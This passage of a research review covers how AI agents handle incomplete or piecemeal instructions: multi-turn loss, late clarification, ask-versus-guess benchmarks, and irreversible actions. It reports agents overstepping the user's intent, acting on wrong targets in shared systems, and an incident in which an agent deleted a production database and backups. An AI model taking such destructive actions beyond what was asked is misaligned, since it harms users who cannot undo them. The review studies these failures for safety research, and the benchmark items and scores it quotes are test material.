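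Most work on sequences of goals has had aims other than keeping options open. *Single-Reset Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning* (2024) breaks a demonstrated movement into a series of goals and passes the value of each goal back to the one before it. This rewards the agent for reaching each goal in a state from which it can reach the next. Because the agent knows the order of the goals, it prepares for the next one and doesn't need to keep many within reach.

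"Reset-free" learning removes resets mainly because somebody has to carry them out on a real robot, so it is less like the fourth procedure than its name suggests. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) resets the world only a few times in training but still evaluates the agent in separate episodes. In *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024), the agent alternates between its task and returning to the start, and may switch early when it is likely to succeed. In both, the final policy still has to solve one goal at a time. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varies how reversible the environment is, which would also be useful in a test of whether agents protect later goals.

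### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users of language models often explain what they want over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when they do, by splitting complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add his rate, his target and the melting, one at a time.

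Another language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The experiment covered 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving math problems. Testing 15 models with ten runs of each condition produced over 200,000 conversations.

Giving the instructions in pieces over time reduced scores by 39 percent on average. Even GPT-4.1, one of the best models, fell from 92 to 71 on math problems and from 93 to 46 on database queries. When the models got all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the loss came mostly from the timing rather than the rewording.

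The models also became erratic. Their best runs got 16 percent worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Two reasoning models did no better than the others.

Laban and Hayashi found four causes. The models attempted full answers too soon, making assumptions about details they had not yet been given. They then relied too much on those answers, gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long replies that introduced more assumptions.

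An early answer can be reasonable. The models got no hint that more information was coming, and an agent that will never learn more should act on its best guess. A wrong answer also carried no direct penalty in this experiment, because the conversation continued. The models went wrong later, when they failed to abandon the guess.

In a follow-up experiment on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91 when it got all the pieces in one message and 59 when it got them one at a time. When a final message repeated all the pieces after the one-at-a-time delivery, it scored 77. It then had the same information as in the first condition, so the remaining loss of 14 points came from what had already been said. A model can always discard its first answer, but in practice that answer works as a weak committing action.

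The tests used models from early 2025 and simulated users, so the size of the loss may be different today. Laban and Hayashi tested two models on instructions split into just two pieces, and both showed the loss.

### The cost of hearing late

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an agent loses options as it works. The study used 84 task variants from *LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with key information deliberately left out of the instructions, and supplied the missing information at a set point in each run. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds on the benchmark where timing mattered most.

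| When the agent gets the missing information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10 percent of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30 percent | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50 percent | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70 percent | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90 percent | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that kept its options open perfectly would do about as well with late information as with early information, provided it had time to use it. These agents lost three quarters of the benefit of learning the goal if they learned it 30 percent of the way through, and all of it at 70 percent. The paper's abstract reports a larger loss, with nearly all of the value gone after the first 10 percent. Information about a missing input, such as which data source to use, lost its value more slowly, probably because agents can find some inputs by exploring. The exact numbers are uncertain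 because each is based on only 5 to 28 combinations of a task and a model.

The agents in these runs could not ask questions and had no reason to expect a message, so the results show how much they commit by default. Telling half of them that a clarification was coming would show whether they can commit less when they have a reason to.

In a separate study of 300 sessions, the agents could ask about the goal. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking about the goal that late in a session helps little.

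Agents can also have trouble following a change of goal that they know about in advance. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), an agent must minimize emissions until it passes a threshold, and then maximize profit. Most of the models drifted from the current goal in both phases, though the newer ones consistently recognized when the goal had changed.

### Ask, guess or investigate

An agent that receives an ambiguous task can ask what the user meant, guess, or do something it can undo while it finds out more. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, each in a complete version and six versions with something unclear or missing. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, each ran in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. In the table, a run succeeds if the agent finishes the intended task without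 breaking any of its rules.

| Instructions | Finished | Followed the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

In some of the failures with a missing goal, the agent had sensibly stopped to ask and nobody answered. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. Success with a missing goal then rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. With missing rules it rose only from 0 to 3.2 percent, because agents rarely ask about unmentioned rules. The zero is partly a result of the design, which gave agents tools that broke the unstated rules. Agents could still have succeeded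 by asking first or by touching as little as possible, but almost none did.

GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna were the two best models with complete instructions, but they ranked fourth and fifth by average score across the incomplete ones. Being good at a task therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment when its instructions are incomplete.

Asking questions can help an agent a lot when someone answers them. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), interacting with a user improved coding agents' performance by up to 74 percent on software problems with details removed.

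Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to retry the payment. But the records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a retry would charge customers twice. The agent should therefore treat the instruction as evidence of what the owner wants, as the machine in an assistance game does, and check the records before changing anything.

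Liu and colleagues found that in 100 real conversations between users and coding agents, 56 percent of the opening instructions left out something the task needed. The project itself contained enough information for agents to infer about half of the useful requirements that users added later. They then built 64 tasks with five requirements each, all of which an agent could discover by reading the project's files or running experiments. Eight frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with a partial instruction than with a full one. The gap remained when the models could submit up to four times and received feedback on what had gone wrong.

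Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence raised their scores by 16 to 34 points over following it literally. When agents still failed, they often had not opened the record that would have settled the question, or had fixed the case the user mentioned without finding the rule behind it. Reading a file takes little effort and closes off no options, so these agents failed to gather information that was easy to get.

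### Actions that can't be undone

A wrong guess matters much more when the agent can't undo it. Suppose the right action is worth 1 and asking first reduces that value by 0.05. If the agent can undo a wrong guess and then do the right thing, and undoing it reduces the value by 0.1, guessing is better than asking whenever the agent is more than 50 percent sure. If the agent can't undo a wrong guess, and the guess reduces the value by 10, the agent should guess only when it is more than 99.5 percent sure.

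Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether agents become more careful in this way. Their 69 tasks were software maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. Each task came in 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the action and the target, and in whether they placed the action on a contained system or on a shared one where a mistake would spread and be permanent. The researchers turned off the usual requests for permission and ran the agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex 5.1 mini and DeepSeek V4, in three harnesses.

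The agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs on a contained system and 64.0 percent on a shared one. Whether a mistake would be permanent made almost no difference to whether they acted, although it should matter most. Only the instruction changed, so the agents might have been more cautious if they had also seen the danger in the system itself.

As the target became less clear, the share of runs in which the agent acted fell only from 71 to 60 percent. Among those runs, the share in which it did the right thing and nothing more fell from 68 to 9 percent, and it acted on a wrong target in 75 percent. Guesses this poor would not be worth making even if the agent could undo them.

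Depending on the system, agents went beyond the user's intention in 56 to 68 percent of the runs in which they acted. (The abstract gives this range for all runs, but the range for all runs is 27 to 46 percent.) Ji and colleagues connect these results to real accidents, such as one in 2026 in which an agent reportedly working on a test system for a company called PocketOS deleted the company's production database and backups.

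When the agents did not act, they almost never refused outright. Some asked questions, and others analyzed the problem or did a dry run, both of which Ji and colleagues count as silent failures. A dry run keeps the user's options open, but it is of little use unless the agent also says what it needs to know.

### Failing to notice, or noticing and guessing anyway

These agents may guess because they don't detect that anything is missing, or they may detect it and guess anyway. The first problem calls for better detection, and the second for training or software that makes asking worthwhile.

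There is evidence that models miss ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares standard estimates of a model's uncertainty and finds them lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the model gets wrong. The model settles on one reading and answers accordingly each time, so its estimated uncertainty is low. Some models recognize ambiguity better when they have to state their uncertainty in words.

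Agents also seem to notice some gaps more easily than others. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less clear, perhaps because they could see several candidates and ask which was right. They did not ask steadily more as the intended action became vaguer. The missing rules in AM-Bench are a stronger example of a gap that is hard to notice, since an agent may see no sign that a rule exists.

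*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives evidence that language models notice when a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. It tested ten models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. An example is "Who played Annie?", which has several answers because there are several film versions. Most of the models recognized 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when the models simply had to answer, even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

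The gap is smaller than it looks, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. If a model labels 70 percent of all questions ambiguous, the label is little evidence that it detected ambiguity in a particular question. Asking about ambiguity may also prompt a model to look for it. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers because human raters find them helpful, but did not test this.

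Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a question contains enough information to be answered. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that probes did this well for single questions in six open models, and that a probe trained on one set of math problems also worked on another. But in conversations where the information arrived over several messages, the same probes usually indicated that the model had enough one or two messages too early. Probes trained on such conversations did much better, but no better than a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages. The models may therefore not track whether they have enough information.

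*FinInteract* (2026) finds that probes can detect the type of ambiguity in a financial question inside open models, but that models often don't act on this information.

Experiments that force a model to ask questions are better evidence, because they change its behavior directly. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) used logic problems with three missing pieces of information and rejected any answer given before the model had asked three questions. The models improved, which suggests that they could find out what they needed but stopped too early. The harness also affects how often a model asks. In Ji and colleagues' runs, Codex 5.1 mini asked for clarification 32 percent of the time in its maker's own harness and 11 percent of the time in another. Because the model was the same, its ability to notice missing information probably was too, although one harness may prompt it to look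 harder.

These results suggest that models often detect a missing fact and answer anyway, at least when the gap is visible in the question. They are worse at detecting a missing rule or recognizing when they know enough during a conversation. But asking more questions would not solve the whole problem. Kamiński and colleagues used a probe to make models ask a question whenever information seemed to be missing, and a simulated user answered. The probe was right 74 to 88 percent of the time when it triggered a question, and the models' final success was within 8 points of what they achieved with perfect detection. Even so, they did not reliably do better than models without the probe. Most of the remaining loss came from how the models used the answers.
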